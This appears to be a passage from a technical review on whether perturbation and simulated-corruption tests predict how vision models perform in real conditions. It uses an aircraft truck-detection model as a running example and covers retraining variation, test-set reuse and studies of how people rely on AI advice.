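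### Models that have already seen the test conditions

Most of the models in these studies were trained on curated datasets such as ImageNet and CIFAR-10. Many newer models are trained on huge collections of web images. In *LAION-C*, Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) easily found blurred, noisy, foggy and heavily compressed images in one such collection, LAION. A high score on ImageNet-C may therefore only mean that the model's training data included similar images.

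The researchers built a test with unfamiliar conditions by inventing six distortions that hardly ever occur on the web. One rebuilds the photograph from small tiles that are themselves pictures, and another cuts it into bent vertical lines. The new test differs more from LAION than ImageNet-C does, with distances of about 70 and 40 on a standard measure for comparing image collections. Across 58 models, scores on the new test were lower and varied much more than on ImageNet-C. The best models still matched or beat the best of 19 people, who saw each picture for 2.5 seconds.

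These distortions help researchers test whether a model can handle something truly new. They are less useful to a team working with an aircraft, which will encounter haze but never a mosaic of tiles. Haze in the pretraining data helps that team just as haze in augmented photographs does. But if the model was pretrained on hazy web images, a good haze score is little evidence of how it will perform in conditions those images don't contain, such as the output of an unusual sensor.

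Real shifted data can also resemble a model's training data. Hendrycks and colleagues report that pretraining on a billion Instagram pictures cut one model's error on ImageNet-R from 57.5% to 24.2%. But Instagram has many drawings and paintings, so ImageNet-R may not have been a shift for that model. Its effective robustness would then be large because the baseline comes from models trained only on photographs.

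*CNS-Bench* (2025) shows that the ranking of models can change with the strength of an artificial corruption, so an average over all strengths may not predict the ranking at any one of them. It also reports that a ResNet-50 fine-tuned on equal parts synthetic and ImageNet images did better on a real shifted dataset without doing significantly worse on ImageNet.

Nakai, Fadhloun and colleagues (2026), in *Generalization Measures under Controlled Covariate Shift*, tested whether quantities that a developer can calculate before seeing any altered test pictures predict the drop from training accuracy to accuracy on altered pictures. They trained three types of small network on CIFAR-10 with many settings and used each quantity to try to pick the network with the smallest drop. On a scale from 0 (the best possible pick) to 1 (the worst), random choice scored 0.394, clean validation accuracy scored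 0.178, and a measure of how strongly the loss reacts to small input changes scored 0.135. The uncertainty ranges of the last two scores overlap, and a network with a small drop can still have low accuracy. Quantities that predicted performance on clean pictures did not reliably predict it on altered ones. Nakai and colleagues state that their results are no evidence about natural shifts, transformers or larger datasets, so they don't help answer whether perturbation tests predict performance on field data.

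### Simulated weather against photographs from the road

Few published studies compare a simulated disturbance directly with the real one. NRTK's developers were still making that comparison for their sensor models in February 2026. The blurry Flickr photographs were taken with unknown cameras and settings.

*Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?* (Agnihotri, Schader and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to answering this question for driving. The researchers tested models that label every pixel of a street scene, all trained on the same daytime pictures from the Cityscapes dataset. They used simulated corruptions of medium strength and ACDC, a collection of real street photographs taken at night and in fog, rain and snow.

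| Simulated | Real | Correlation across models |
|---|---|---|
| Average of 15 corruptions | All of ACDC | 0.759 |
| Snow | Snow | 0.867 |
| Frost | Fog | 0.680 |
| Fog | Fog | 0.349 |
| Brightness | Night | 0.270 |

Simulated snow predicted the ranking in real snow well, although it doesn't look much like real snow. Simulated frost predicted performance in real fog better than simulated fog did. A tester therefore can't tell from a corruption's name or how realistic it looks whether it will predict performance in the real condition. *SemSegBench & DetecBench* (2025) reports the same pattern from the same kind of comparison with ACDC, so it isn't independent confirmation.

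Agnihotri and colleagues conclude that simulated corruptions are a reliable proxy, at least for comparing models. But they correlate raw scores, and both scores may be high simply because a model is good. The partial correlation removes this effect. With $S$ for the simulated score, $R$ for the real one and $C$ for clean accuracy, it is

$$r_{SR \cdot C} = \frac{r_{SR} - r_{SC}\, r_{RC}}{\sqrt{(1 - r_{SC}^2)(1 - r_{RC}^2)}}$$

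The headline correlation of 0.759 between the two scores is compatible with either a negligible or a strong relationship after controlling for clean accuracy. If clean accuracy correlated at 0.87 with each score, that alone would produce a correlation of 0.757 between them, and the partial correlation would be about 0.01. If it correlated at 0.5 with each, the partial correlation would be 0.68.

A correlation also measures only how closely the simulated and real tests agree on the ranking of models. A team that wants to know how much haze its model tolerates needs accuracy to fall below the required level at the same visibility in simulated haze as in real haze, and perfect agreement on ranking doesn't guarantee this.

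### A study for one aircraft

Defenders of artificial tests can claim that, among models with equal clean accuracy, a test of one disturbance sometimes predicts performance under the same disturbance in reality. The evidence is best for blur. Critics can claim that an average over many corruptions is a poor predictor of performance on photographs from a new place, and that clean accuracy is often a better one. Both claims can be true, but the team with the vehicle model can't learn from either whether its own haze test works. It could find out as follows.

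1. Train about 60 models that it might really use, with different designs, pretraining, augmentation and seeds, and keep versions from several stages of training. Many of them should have similar clean accuracy.
2. Measure each model's clean accuracy and its accuracy in simulated haze, and record the predictions before anyone runs the models on field photographs.
3. Photograph the same roads in clear and hazy weather on at least a dozen flights, with parked test trucks and an instrument that measures visibility. Then add simulated haze of the measured density to the clear photographs.
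4. Test whether the simulated score improves the prediction of real accuracy.

For the last step, let $F_i$, $C_i$ and $P_i$ be model $i$'s accuracy in real haze, on clean data and in simulated haze. The team fits

$$\Phi^{-1}(F_i) = a + b\,\Phi^{-1}(C_i) + c\,\Phi^{-1}(P_i)$$

with and without the last term, leaving out some models each time and predicting their real accuracy. If the last term doesn't reduce the error on the models left out, the haze test has added nothing measurable to clean accuracy. The team should leave out all versions of a network together, because they resemble each other, and resample whole flights to estimate the uncertainty.

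The number of models matters as much as the number of photographs. With 20 independent models, an observed correlation of 0.5 has a 95% interval of about 0.07 to 0.77, and with 60 the interval narrows to about 0.28 to 0.67. Training 60 small detectors is feasible, but a team with a large pretrained model may have to use 60 fine-tuned versions of it, which are less independent.

Labelling the hazy photographs will probably be the largest expense. *Agreement-on-the-Line* (2022) describes a way to label fewer of them. When models' accuracies follow a line, the share of photographs on which two models agree tends to follow nearly the same line, and measuring agreement takes no labels. The method is unreliable when accuracies don't follow a line, so the team would still need labelled photographs from some flights to check whether they do.

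The team should also compare the models it would have chosen using each test. Suppose the model with the best clean accuracy gets 78% right in real haze, the one with the best simulated haze score gets 82%, and the best of all 60 gets 83%. Choosing by the simulated haze score would then recover four of the five percentage points that the team would lose by choosing by clean accuracy alone. The team would have to repeat the comparison on snow before using the haze score to choose a model for the snowy region.

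## Do early results still hold for the finished model?

A study of 60 models can show that accuracy in simulated haze predicts accuracy in real haze for similar models, but the model that eventually flies won't be one of those 60. Its developers may have added photographs, switched to a larger network, shrunk it to fit the aircraft's computer and retrained it many times since the first prototype, so the prototype's haze score may no longer apply.

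The Department of Defense expects this problem in its own programmes. Because developers keep retraining machine learning models, testers no longer have one fixed version to test, and their evaluation also has to apply to versions they haven't tested. The department says this may require a wider range of evidence and will probably take more time and money.

### What a team can test early

Some checks need no model at all. The department lists three questions that a team can answer before it has even compared alternative systems:

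- Is there enough relevant data with useful labels, and if photographs of the snowy region are scarce, is there a credible way to make synthetic ones?
- Can the aircraft supply the power, cooling and computing that the model will probably need?
- Can people work with the model in the way the plan assumes?

The available computing power also limits which safeguards the team can add later. A runtime monitor that runs the model on ten altered copies of every photograph needs about ten times as much computing power, which a small aircraft may not have.

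The department considers tests of a model's brittleness and of how people interact with it essential to judging feasibility once development has started. It requires formal confirmation of feasibility only for major programmes but recommends it for all. It says inadequate feasibility assessments have led to some of its most costly failures.

A project can be feasible even if most prototypes fail. Suppose the vehicle model needs 80% accuracy at 2.8 pixels of blur, and the developers train ten prototypes. If one reaches 82%, and stays above 80% on photographs that weren't used to select it, the requirement is achievable, though the developers still have to learn how to train such a model reliably. If the best one reaches only 55%, they probably need different data, another type of model or a steadier camera mount, and they can still choose among these.

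The team also tests its data. Researchers can measure how closely the training and test photographs resemble each other, but the department says they generally lack measures of how well either set matches the conditions of use. Experts have to judge that match until test results are available, and the department wants users and operators fully involved because a mismatch is expensive to fix later. An operator might notice, for example, that nearly all the trucks in the photographs are moving, although most of those she looks for are parked.

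Surprise adequacy, one of the measures the department mentions, measures how far an input is from the training data. *When Ambiguity Meets Atypicality* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier studies in which it did not correlate with finding faults. It may still help a team compare two datasets, but a test set full of photographs that score high on it won't necessarily expose more errors.

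Labels are often scarce at this stage. Li and colleagues propose a method that ranks unlabelled inputs so that people can label the likely errors first. It combines two scores. The ambiguity score is high when an input's features lie about as close to another class as to the class the model chose. The atypicality score is high when few training examples of the chosen class lie nearby. In 18 comparisons with earlier methods, on images and text, the combined ranking came first 14 times and second four times.

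A team that can label only 500 photographs could find weak spots sooner this way. It couldn't estimate accuracy from those photographs, though, because the method chose ones the model probably gets wrong. To estimate accuracy, the team would have to use some of the 500 labels on a random sample.

The department's advice dates from February 2025. A few months later, Jordan and Sparrow (2025) announced plans in *Early and Developmental Test and Evaluation of AI-Enabled Systems* for a second edition of the advice, with more on generative AI, formal methods and risk management. The first edition is probably still current, since the Defense Acquisition University's *Policies and Guides Change Log* still listed only that edition in April 2026. The log is weak evidence, though, because it also omits the Department of Defense's September 2025 guidebook on autonomous systems.

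Binding rules are further behind. The Department of Defense's undated web page *Developmental Test & Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence Enabled Systems* says that the responsible office has no formally approved policy yet and refers readers to the guidebook. GAO, which audits US government agencies for Congress, found in *Weapon Systems Testing* (2025) that the department needs to update its testing policies to support its own modernization efforts.

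### Three sizes of test

Pomales and Charnetzki (2025), in *Measuring and Influencing Trustworthiness of AI Enabled Systems*, argue that defence programmes should make testing a process that begins with the system's life cycle, instead of treating it as a single event. But a team that retrains its model every few days can't repeat a full parameter sweep each time, let alone a test flight through haze. It can instead run larger tests at more important points in development. The table shows one possible plan for the vehicle model. It uses invented test sizes and assumes 60 milliseconds per photograph, the speed of the small detector in the earlier examples.

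| When | What the team runs | Photographs | Computing time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every build (each new version after a change) | 500 photographs, unaltered and with four disturbances at one level each | Always the same files | 2.5 minutes |
| Every candidate for the next stage | 2,000 photographs, with five disturbances at 30 levels each | A larger set that the team also reuses | 5 hours |
| Every major decision | 1,000 photographs, unaltered and with five disturbances at the required level | A new, sealed set | 6 minutes |

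The last test takes little computing, but it is the most expensive because someone has to fly, photograph and label for it every time.

The small suite can alert the team when a new build performs worse. Since every build runs on the same files, the team can compare builds photograph by photograph. Suppose a new build gets 15 blurred photographs wrong that the previous one got right, and corrects five others. Accuracy has fallen by two percentage points, with a 95% interval of about 0.3 to 3.7 points, so the developers should look at those 15 photographs before they continue.

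Frequent testing can raise too many false alarms and still miss a slow decline. If the alarm goes off by chance for one harmless build in 20, it will go off about ten times in 200 builds, and the developers may start to ignore it. If each build loses one photograph more than it gains, no comparison with the previous build will look alarming, but the model will have lost four points after 20 builds. The team should therefore also compare each build with a fixed older one.

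A candidate model that does well by itself moves into the complete system in stages. The Department of Defense describes a typical order: a purely digital simulation, then simulation combined with real hardware, then prototype equipment, and finally equipment close to the production version. Each stage is more realistic and takes more manual work. If testers trace a failure to the model at a late stage, the developers may have to go back to the data and repeat the earlier tests, while the engineers working on the rest of the system want to carry on. The two smaller tests make it quicker to go back because the files and scripts are ready.

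The department also wants teams to keep test data from all of development. Before a system enters operational testing, in which ordinary service members use it under realistic conditions, reviewers will be interested in any significant change in performance, especially one caused by a small change in conditions. A complete series of sweeps can show whether such a weakness appeared in one candidate or all of them.

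New Pentagon rules for software take a similar approach. Harper (2026) reports in *Pentagon sets procedures for AI-assisted software development* that the department's chief information officer signed them on 31 August 2026 and that they took effect on 8 September. According to ExecutiveGov's *DOW CIO Issues Accelerated Mission Software Policy*, the rules connect operational evaluations with the automated pipelines that build and deliver software, and call for planning tests early in development. They cover software in general and don't replace the missing policy on testing AI.

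### How a test set wears out

A test set gives a fair estimate of accuracy only if nobody has used it to make choices. Suppose the developers train 20 versions of the vehicle model, each of which would get exactly 90% of new photographs right. On a test set of 1,000 photographs, their scores will vary by chance, with a standard deviation of about 0.95 percentage points. If the scores are independent, the highest of the 20 will be on average 1.87 standard deviations above the mean, or about 91.8%. The version with that score will still get only 90% of new photographs right.

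In reality, the 20 versions would make many of the same mistakes, which reduces the effect. If each pair of versions differs in correctness on only 4% of the photographs, the winner's score is too high by about 0.8 points instead of 1.8. This may help explain why Recht and colleagues found so little sign of overfitting to the ImageNet test set after years of competition on it.

The damage is greater when developers act on individual test photographs. If they look at the trucks that the model missed in haze and collect training photographs like them, the next version will improve on those trucks more than on others. This is good practice, and it is what the small suite is for. But after a few months, a score of 95% on the suite mainly shows that the developers have fixed the problems they could see.

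The sealed set avoids both effects if an independent evaluator keeps it, opens it once per decision and tells the developers the result without sharing the photographs. Once the decision is final, the photographs can join the larger reusable set. The evaluator should keep some of the disturbances secret too.

Even with a new test set for each attempt, a model can pass by chance. A model whose true accuracy is 88% has about a 3% chance of scoring at least 90% on 1,000 photographs. If the developers submit 20 models of that quality, each tested on a new set, the chance that at least one passes is roughly 45%. The evaluator therefore has to record the number of attempts and, after several failures, require a clearer margin or a second test.

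### One design, many possible models

Suppose the team makes no mistakes, and its prototype correctly classifies 84% of the hazy photographs in a sealed set. The developers then retrain the same design on the same data for delivery. The new copy may do worse on hazy photographs even if it matches the prototype's accuracy on clean ones.

The ImageNet classifiers and eye-disease models of D'Amour and colleagues varied in this way, even though they differed only in the random seed. If one of the 50 ImageNet classifiers were the prototype and another the finished model, their accuracy would typically differ by about 0.14 percentage points on clean photographs and 3.4 points on pixelated ones (the standard deviation times the square root of two).

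Besides the seed, other sources of chance are the order in which the model sees its training examples and the way different versions of software libraries carry out the calculations, according to *Towards Multi-Fidelity Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning-Based Systems* (Seif, Sonanis and colleagues, 2024). A finished model usually also differs from its prototype in deliberate ways, so the variation between seeds probably understates how much a robustness score can change.

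If a team compares two designs by training one copy of each, and one copy is three points better on pixelated photographs, the designs may well be equal. With the variation that D'Amour and colleagues measured, a gap of at least three points would occur by chance more than a third of the time. With five copies of each design, the standard error of the difference between the averages falls to about 1.5 points, and a three-point gap becomes fairly good evidence that one design is better.

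Variation between training runs also matters when a team predicts whether the finished model will meet a requirement. Suppose five copies of the vehicle model score 78, 80, 81, 83 and 84% in haze, and the operator needs 80%. The average, 81.2%, is high enough, but the aircraft will carry only one copy, which could score lower. If scores follow a bell curve, the next training run has about a one in three chance of scoring below 80%, even though the prototype happened to score 84%.

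The team can look for a change in the data or the training that raises all five scores, or it can deliver the best of the five copies without retraining it. If it delivers the best copy, it has used the haze test to choose, so it needs a sealed set to confirm the result. If it later retrains the model, perhaps to add a new type of truck, it can't assume that the new copy will be as good in haze as the old one.

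Training five copies is easy with a small detector but may be too expensive with a very large model. Many teams take a large model that someone else has trained and adjust it to their task. They can repeat the adjustment with several seeds, but that doesn't show how much the results would have changed if the original model had been trained with a different seed.

### A better version with new failures

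Even when a new version is clearly better overall, some earlier results may no longer hold. Suppose accuracy on 1,000 photographs rises from 90 to 92%, while 3% of the photographs are newly wrong. The other figures follow:

| | New version right | New version wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old version right | 870 | 30 | 900 |
| Old version wrong | 50 | 50 | 100 |
| Total | 920 | 80 | 1,000 |

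If the new version gets 20 more photographs right overall but fails on 30 that the old version got right, it must get 50 right that the old version got wrong. Based on the two accuracies alone, the share of new failures could be anywhere from 0 to 8%, so the team has to compare the versions on each photograph.

Next the team should check which kinds of photographs flipped. Suppose 150 of the photographs are hazy, and the old version got 120 of them right, or 80%. If 25 of the 30 losses and only five of the 50 gains are hazy, the new version gets 100 of them right, or 67%. The model has become better overall but unusable in haze. If the team had kept the old version's haze curve and updated only the clean accuracy, it would have approved the change.

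Some flips come from ordinary variation between training runs, not from the developers' change. To find out how many, the team can retrain the old version on the same data with a new seed. If the retrained model gets 25 photographs wrong that the original got right, this variation accounts for most of the 30 losses. If it gets only five newly wrong, the developers should look for the cause in what they changed.

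A team may also decide that some failures are unacceptable however good the average score is. It can put 100 photographs that the model must get right into the small test suite and reject any build that fails on one of them. This rule can block a build that fixes 50 errors elsewhere, so the list should contain only cases that matter to the operator. The operator may also have learned where the old version fails, so new failures could catch her unprepared.

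### What early tests are good for

The Department of Defense wants testers involved early, mainly to reduce the number of problems that surface late, when the design is mature and hard to modify. This is a reason to test prototypes for robustness rather than wait for the final version, even though a retrained model can lose several points in haze.

An early test can serve this purpose without predicting the final score. Suppose all five copies of the prototype miss most trucks on snow at dusk, and so do five copies of a second design. The cause is probably in the data all ten share, and the next version will probably have the same weakness unless someone collects photographs of snow at dusk. If only one of the ten copies has the weakness, more photographs may still help, but the developers have less reason to pay for another flight. Training copies with different seeds therefore helps a team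 distinguish findings about its data or design from findings about one copy.

Early tests can also reveal a trade-off between missed detections and false alarms. The department suggests that developers train several models they don't plan to deploy, each penalizing these two errors differently. One version of the vehicle model might miss 5% of trucks and raise 200 false alarms a day, while another might miss 12% and raise 20. The exact numbers will change with the next training run, but the operator can already say which kind of model she could work with, and the developers can set their training goal to match.

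A similar comparison is useful for worst-case behaviour. The department warns that improving a machine learning model's average performance can make its worst errors worse, whereas in physical systems average and worst-case performance improve together. If each gain in clean accuracy during the first months comes with larger errors in haze, the team should find out before it spends a year raising clean accuracy.

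Seif and colleagues give an example of an early finding that could guide a design. They describe a system that finds and tracks people and vehicles in drone video. A map of its errors shows that most missed or misplaced detections lie near the edges of the picture. A team could respond by making neighbouring pictures overlap, so that a truck at the edge of one appears nearer the middle of another. This might still help after retraining, even if the error rate changed.

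Such a map also helps when the government can't see the developer's test data, which is often proprietary, and when different organisations run the early and late tests under conditions that differ in realism. Seif and colleagues recommend that developers share summaries of their results and document how realistic each test was. In their example, the tests range from deliberately blurred video to footage from drones with better or worse cameras. Without such records, nobody can tell whether a lower score in a later test comes from a changed model or a harder test.

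The evidence for these benefits is thin. The drone system is a hypothetical example, and the department argues for early involvement without citing a case in which an early robustness test changed a design. To measure the benefit, a programme would have to publish what its prototype tests found, what the developers changed as a result, and how the finished model performed under the same conditions. The argument from cost is strong even without such a record, but a team can't use it to work out how much of its budget to spend on early tests.

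### Will the test software last as long as the project?

To compare a prototype with a model finished four years later, a team needs to run the same tests on both. Many of these tests depend on free software that somebody else maintains. Owotogbe and colleagues studied how long such software stays under development, using a sample of 28 robustness-testing tools from GitHub.

The tools came out between 2016 and 2025, mostly from universities. Most test deep networks against inputs altered to deceive them, and fewer support language models or models that combine images and text. In January 2026, five were still active, 22 had no recent code changes, and one had been closed to changes by its owner. CleverHans, a well-known library for adversarial testing, was inactive despite having more than 6,400 stars on GitHub, where users star projects to bookmark them.

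Owotogbe and colleagues then estimated how long a tool stays active before its first 180 days without changes, using a method that accounts for tools that haven't stopped yet. The median was 40.63 months, or about 3.4 years. An estimated 92.4% of tools were still active after one year and 30.4% after five, so a tool still active after one year has about a 33% chance of being active four years later. These estimates are rough because they are based on 28 tools.

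A small program that blurs photographs may need no changes for years, unless the software it depends on changes. Owotogbe and colleagues found that maintainers often dealt with changes to programming interfaces, removal of outdated functions and compatibility with older versions. If nobody does this work, the program may stop running when the team updates its machine learning library.

The Pentagon's software rules now require a risk assessment of open-source components, including whether someone will support them. Owotogbe and colleagues recommend recording a tool's exact version, its maintenance status and the other software it needs along with the results. A team that simulates haze with NRTK, for instance, can also save the altered photographs and run a model on the same files years later, even if the tool no longer works.

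If the team has to replace a tool, it should run both the old and new tools on the same version of the model. If accuracy in haze is 81% with the old tool and 77% with the new one at the same setting, the new tool's haze is harder for the model, and four points of any later drop may come from the change of tool.

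## Do people work better with a more stable model?

If the vehicle model's haze score predicts its accuracy in real haze and still holds after retraining, the operator gets fewer wrong answers from the model in haze. Whether she also makes better decisions depends on how she uses those answers. Researchers have tested parts of this question in experiments, often with online participants and simplified tasks.

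### Fewer errors, more predictable errors and better warnings

A change to a model can help a team in several ways that are easy to confuse. The model may make fewer errors, or it may make just as many but in conditions that the operator recognises. Or it may come with a warning, such as a confidence score, that marks its doubtful answers. The table extends the earlier example of 1,000 photographs, with an operator who correctly judges 80% of those she checks herself.

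| Model | Model's errors | Team's errors |
|---|---|---|
| Errors scattered at random | 100 | 100 |
| Fewer errors, still scattered | 60 | 60 |
| 80 of the errors in the 150 foggy photographs | 100 | 50 |
| Errors scattered, but a warning on 100 photographs covers 60 of them | 100 | 60 |

In the last row, the operator checks the 100 marked photographs and gets 20 wrong, and she misses the 40 unmarked errors. The team therefore makes 60 errors, the same as with the model that makes only 60 errors, so a trial that counts only the team's errors can't show whether an improvement came from a better model or a better warning.

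A robustness test of the model alone measures the number of errors directly. It can also measure part of their predictability, if the tester records conditions that an operator can see. Let $w_c$ be the share of photographs taken in condition $c$, $e_c$ the model's error rate there and $\bar e$ its overall error rate. The share of the variation in errors that the conditions explain is

$$S = \frac{\sum_c w_c\,(e_c-\bar e)^2}{\bar e\,(1-\bar e)}$$

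$S$ is 37% for the model that fails mostly in fog and zero for the model with scattered errors, although both are 90% accurate. But a high $S$ doesn't mean that operators will notice the pattern.

Testers can assess a warning without people too, by counting the errors it catches and the correct answers it flags by mistake, as Dario and colleagues did for the runway detector. To find out whether users pay attention to the warning, testers still have to run a study with them.

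### Learning where a model fails

*Beyond Accuracy: The Role of Mental Models in Human-AI Team Performance* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019) tested whether people learn a model's pattern of errors. Workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk played a game in which a simulated AI called Marvin recommended whether to label each object on an assembly line defective. The worker either accepted the recommendation or pressed a button that computed the right answer. Accepting a correct recommendation earned 4 cents, and accepting a wrong one cost 16 cents. Computing earned nothing, so accepting paid off on average only when Marvin was right more than 80% of the time.

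The workers themselves couldn't judge the objects, so they could earn money only by working out when Marvin failed, for example on every small circle. One worker first concluded that small red circles were the problem and then lost money on small blue ones. Later she realised that colour didn't matter, and she made most of her wrong decisions before round 45.

Bansal and colleagues hired 25 workers for each condition and varied the rule behind Marvin's errors. Teams scored higher when a single combination of two features caused the errors than when either of two combinations could. Scores generally fell as the number of visible features grew.

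They also varied how strictly Marvin's errors followed the rule. When Marvin was wrong only on objects that fitted the rule, even if not on all of them, the share of workers who chose the best action rose over time towards 100%. When it was wrong on 85% of the objects that fitted the rule and 15% of the others, the share stayed close to 50%.

Some of that difference may come from the payments. When Marvin made no errors on objects outside the rule, accepting earned 4 cents every time. When it made 15% errors on them, accepting earned an average of only 0.85 × 4 − 0.15 × 16 = 1 cent, because each error lost 16 cents, as much as four correct answers earned. The workers therefore had less to gain from learning the pattern, which was also harder to learn.

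The result still suggests why people might work poorly with a brittle model. Bansal and colleagues point out that inputs a model treats differently may look identical to a person, so errors that follow a rule can look random to an operator. Counting how often predictions flip under changes too small for people to see can reveal this problem. But a low count doesn't guarantee that the errors follow a simple pattern, because a stable model can still fail on many unrelated kinds of input.

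Learning was also easier in the game than in most jobs, because the workers found out after every choice whether it was right. An operator may never hear about the truck she missed. Bansal and colleagues removed the lowest-scoring quarter of workers to exclude people who weren't trying, which probably makes learning look easier than it was. Since Marvin was a simulation, the experiment didn't measure the robustness of any real model.

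### When a more accurate version makes a worse team

Bansal and colleagues also studied updates to models that people have learned to use. They found that a more accurate version can still hurt the team's performance, because it fails in places where people had learned to trust the old one. *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (2019), a short account of this work, describes a user's knowledge of the model as a function that assigns "trust" or "don't trust" to each input. After an update, the user keeps applying the old function until experience corrects it.

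Suppose the old version gets all 900 daytime photographs right and all 100 dusk photographs wrong. The operator has learned to check the dusk photographs herself and gets 20 of them wrong, so the team makes 20 errors in 1,000. The new version is wrong on only 20 dusk photographs but also on 40 daytime ones, so its accuracy rises from 90% to 94%. If the operator keeps her habits, she still makes 20 errors at dusk and now accepts the model's 40 daytime errors, so the team's errors triple to 60.

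Learning when to trust the model may not fix this. If she starts to trust it at dusk, the team still makes 20 errors there. If the daytime errors all fall among 50 photographs of snow, she can handle those herself and make only ten errors on them, bringing the total to 30. If the daytime errors have no visible pattern, the total stays at 60.

Bansal and colleagues measure how well a new version fits people's old habits by its backward compatibility, the share of cases the old version got right that the new one also gets right. Here it is 860 out of 900, or about 96%, even though the change tripled the team's errors. Developers should therefore also check whether the new version's new errors fall on cases that operators no longer examine. Bansal and colleagues suggest adding a training penalty for new errors on cases where people had learned to trust the model, though this may reduce accuracy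 somewhat.

### When the inputs change

A shift in the inputs can have the same effect as an update. The model stays the same, but it begins to fail on photographs for which the operator has learned to accept its answers. *You'd Better Stop! Understanding Human Reliance on Machine Learning Models* (Chiang and Yin, 2021) examines this problem under covariate shift.

Liu, Lai and Tan (2021), in *Understanding the Effect of Out-of-distribution Examples and Interactive Explanations*, ran large randomized experiments on three prediction tasks, varying whether the cases resembled the model's training data. They found a clear difference in human performance between the two kinds of cases, so they advise researchers to test both.

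Liu and colleagues also tried interactive explanations. Participants found the AI's help more useful with these explanations, but their performance improved little. The researchers suspect that the explanations can reinforce people's existing biases. So if an operator says a display helps her, that is weak evidence that it improves her decisions.

Lu and Yin (2021), in *Human Reliance on Machine Learning Models When Performance Feedback is Limited*, found in randomized experiments that without feedback, people judge a model by how often it agrees with them on cases where they feel confident. The fog-prone model is nearly always right on clear photographs, where the operator is confident, so she would think very highly of it. Its pattern of errors is easy to describe, but if she hasn't discovered it, she might follow the model in fog too, and the team would then make 100 errors instead of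 50.

Telling a user the model's clean accuracy may not help her much, even if she understands the figure. *How Stated Accuracy of an AI System and Analogies to Explain Accuracy* (He, Buijsman and Gadiraju, 2023) found that understanding a system's stated accuracy better doesn't necessarily lead people to rely on the system more appropriately.

Even a formula that takes the decision about trust away from the person can suffer from a shift. *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty* (2026) combines a human forecast $\phi_H$ with an AI forecast $\phi_{AI}$, using fixed weights:

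$$\hat\theta = \beta_0 + \beta_1\phi_H + \beta_2\phi_{AI}$$

The test sets the weights using data from all topics except one, measures the squared error on the topic left out, and compares it with the error when the weights come from that topic itself. The difference in error varied widely between topics. For the "price/close" questions, the weights from other topics gave an error 0.165 lower, perhaps because they came from more data. On one of the two datasets, large differences sometimes coincided with a change in how closely the human and AI forecasts moved together. A rule for dividing work between operator and model that was developed on farmland may therefore need revising for snow.

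### Showing people a model's weaknesses

If operators don't discover a model's weak spots, developers could show them. *To Err Is AI! Debugging as an Intervention to Facilitate Appropriate Reliance* (He, Bharos and Gadiraju, 2024) tested this with 234 participants, who had to decide whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake. For each review, participants first answered alone, then saw the AI's advice with the ten words that most influenced it highlighted, and then gave a final answer.

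One group received no training. The other three first worked through eight reviews in which they corrected the highlights and judged whether the advice was right, with feedback after each. One of these groups saw the reviews in random order, another saw the AI's good work first, and the third saw the AI's failures first.

He and colleagues expected the trained participants to get better at judging the AI and to follow its advice more selectively. Instead, the participants relied on it less, and their estimates of its performance didn't become more accurate. He and colleagues think that seeing failures early led people to underestimate the AI. People who overrated their own ability may have been especially quick to reject its advice.

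The choice of training examples may have added to this. The AI's advice was wrong on four of the eight reviews, so anyone who thought these were typical would have concluded that the AI was right only half the time. A team that shows operators the vehicle model's failures in haze should also tell them how often it fails in haze and how often in clear weather.

*Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior* (2023) proposes giving users short descriptions of this kind, covering how an AI performs on particular groups of cases. A parameter sweep could supply the figures. For instance, the operator might read that the model finds 95% of trucks in clear weather but only 60% when haze hides the far end of the road.

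Bansal's workers learned to use their knowledge of a model's weaknesses, while He's participants only became more distrustful. Differences between the tasks probably explain much of this disagreement. A small circle is easy to recognise, and in the simplest version of the game it always meant that Marvin was wrong. A hotel review on which the AI fails may look like any other. The workers also received feedback on every decision, while He's participants received it only in training. Knowledge of a weakness seems most useful when operators can tell from a photograph that the weakness applies.

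If people get a warning for each case, they don't need to recognise the pattern themselves. *Reliable and Trustworthy Machine Learning for Health Using Dataset Shift Detection* (2021) reports a user study in which participants saw a score for how closely an input resembled the model's training data. They rated the models as more trustworthy with the score, a medium-sized effect (r = 0.393), and were more willing to make a medical decision when a positive result came with a high score. With practice they learned to tell familiar inputs from unfamiliar ones, best with images and worst with motion data. These results show that people responded to the score, but not that they made correct decisions more often.

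People can spot some wrong recommendations without such a score. In *Misplaced Trust* (2020), participants rejected wrong recommendations more often than correct ones, although they still relied on the system too much. Participants responded online to described scenarios, so nobody faced real consequences.

### Does the team beat its better member?

A person and a model working together don't necessarily perform better than the better of the two alone. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured people alone, AI alone and the two together.

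On average, the combinations did significantly worse than the better of the person and the AI alone. The difference was 0.23 standard deviations, which would put an average combination at about the 41st percentile of the better one's results alone. This average doesn't show what share of combinations beat the better one. People may still benefit from AI help. He and colleagues note that earlier studies often found people with AI help doing better than people alone but worse than the AI alone.

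According to *Humans and AI* (2024), MIT Sloan's announcement of the results, the losses came in decision-making tasks, while creative tasks showed more promise. MIT Sloan also reports that combinations of people and AI did best where people working alone outperformed the AI.

The meta-analysis's average result is discouraging for this team, because finding trucks in photographs is a decision task and the model in the example is more accurate overall than the operator. But the operator is more accurate than the fog-prone model in fog, so the team can still gain if she takes over there. The meta-analysis doesn't show how often operators take over in the conditions where they are more accurate, and the AI systems in its experiments are now old.

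Some of the performance a team loses when working with an AI may be unrelated to the model's answers. In *Perception of an AI Teammate in an Embodied Control Task* (2025), teams with an apparent AI member did worse than all-human teams, even though a human expert secretly controlled the "AI". Based on the reported statistics, the type of team accounted for about 54% of the variation in performance overall but about 3% in easy tasks, where the difference wasn't statistically significant. The all-human teams also improved more with experience.

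Because a human expert was in control, a weak algorithm can't explain the gap. The label "AI" may not fully explain it either, since the expert may have acted differently from an ordinary teammate. A perturbation test of the model would not have revealed the cause, whatever it was.

### The missing experiment

None of the experiments above varied a model's measured robustness while holding its clean accuracy fixed. Bansal and colleagues varied the pattern of errors, but with a simulated AI. Liu and colleagues varied the inputs rather than the model's robustness. A suitable experiment may exist in the separate research literature on radiology, aviation or target recognition.

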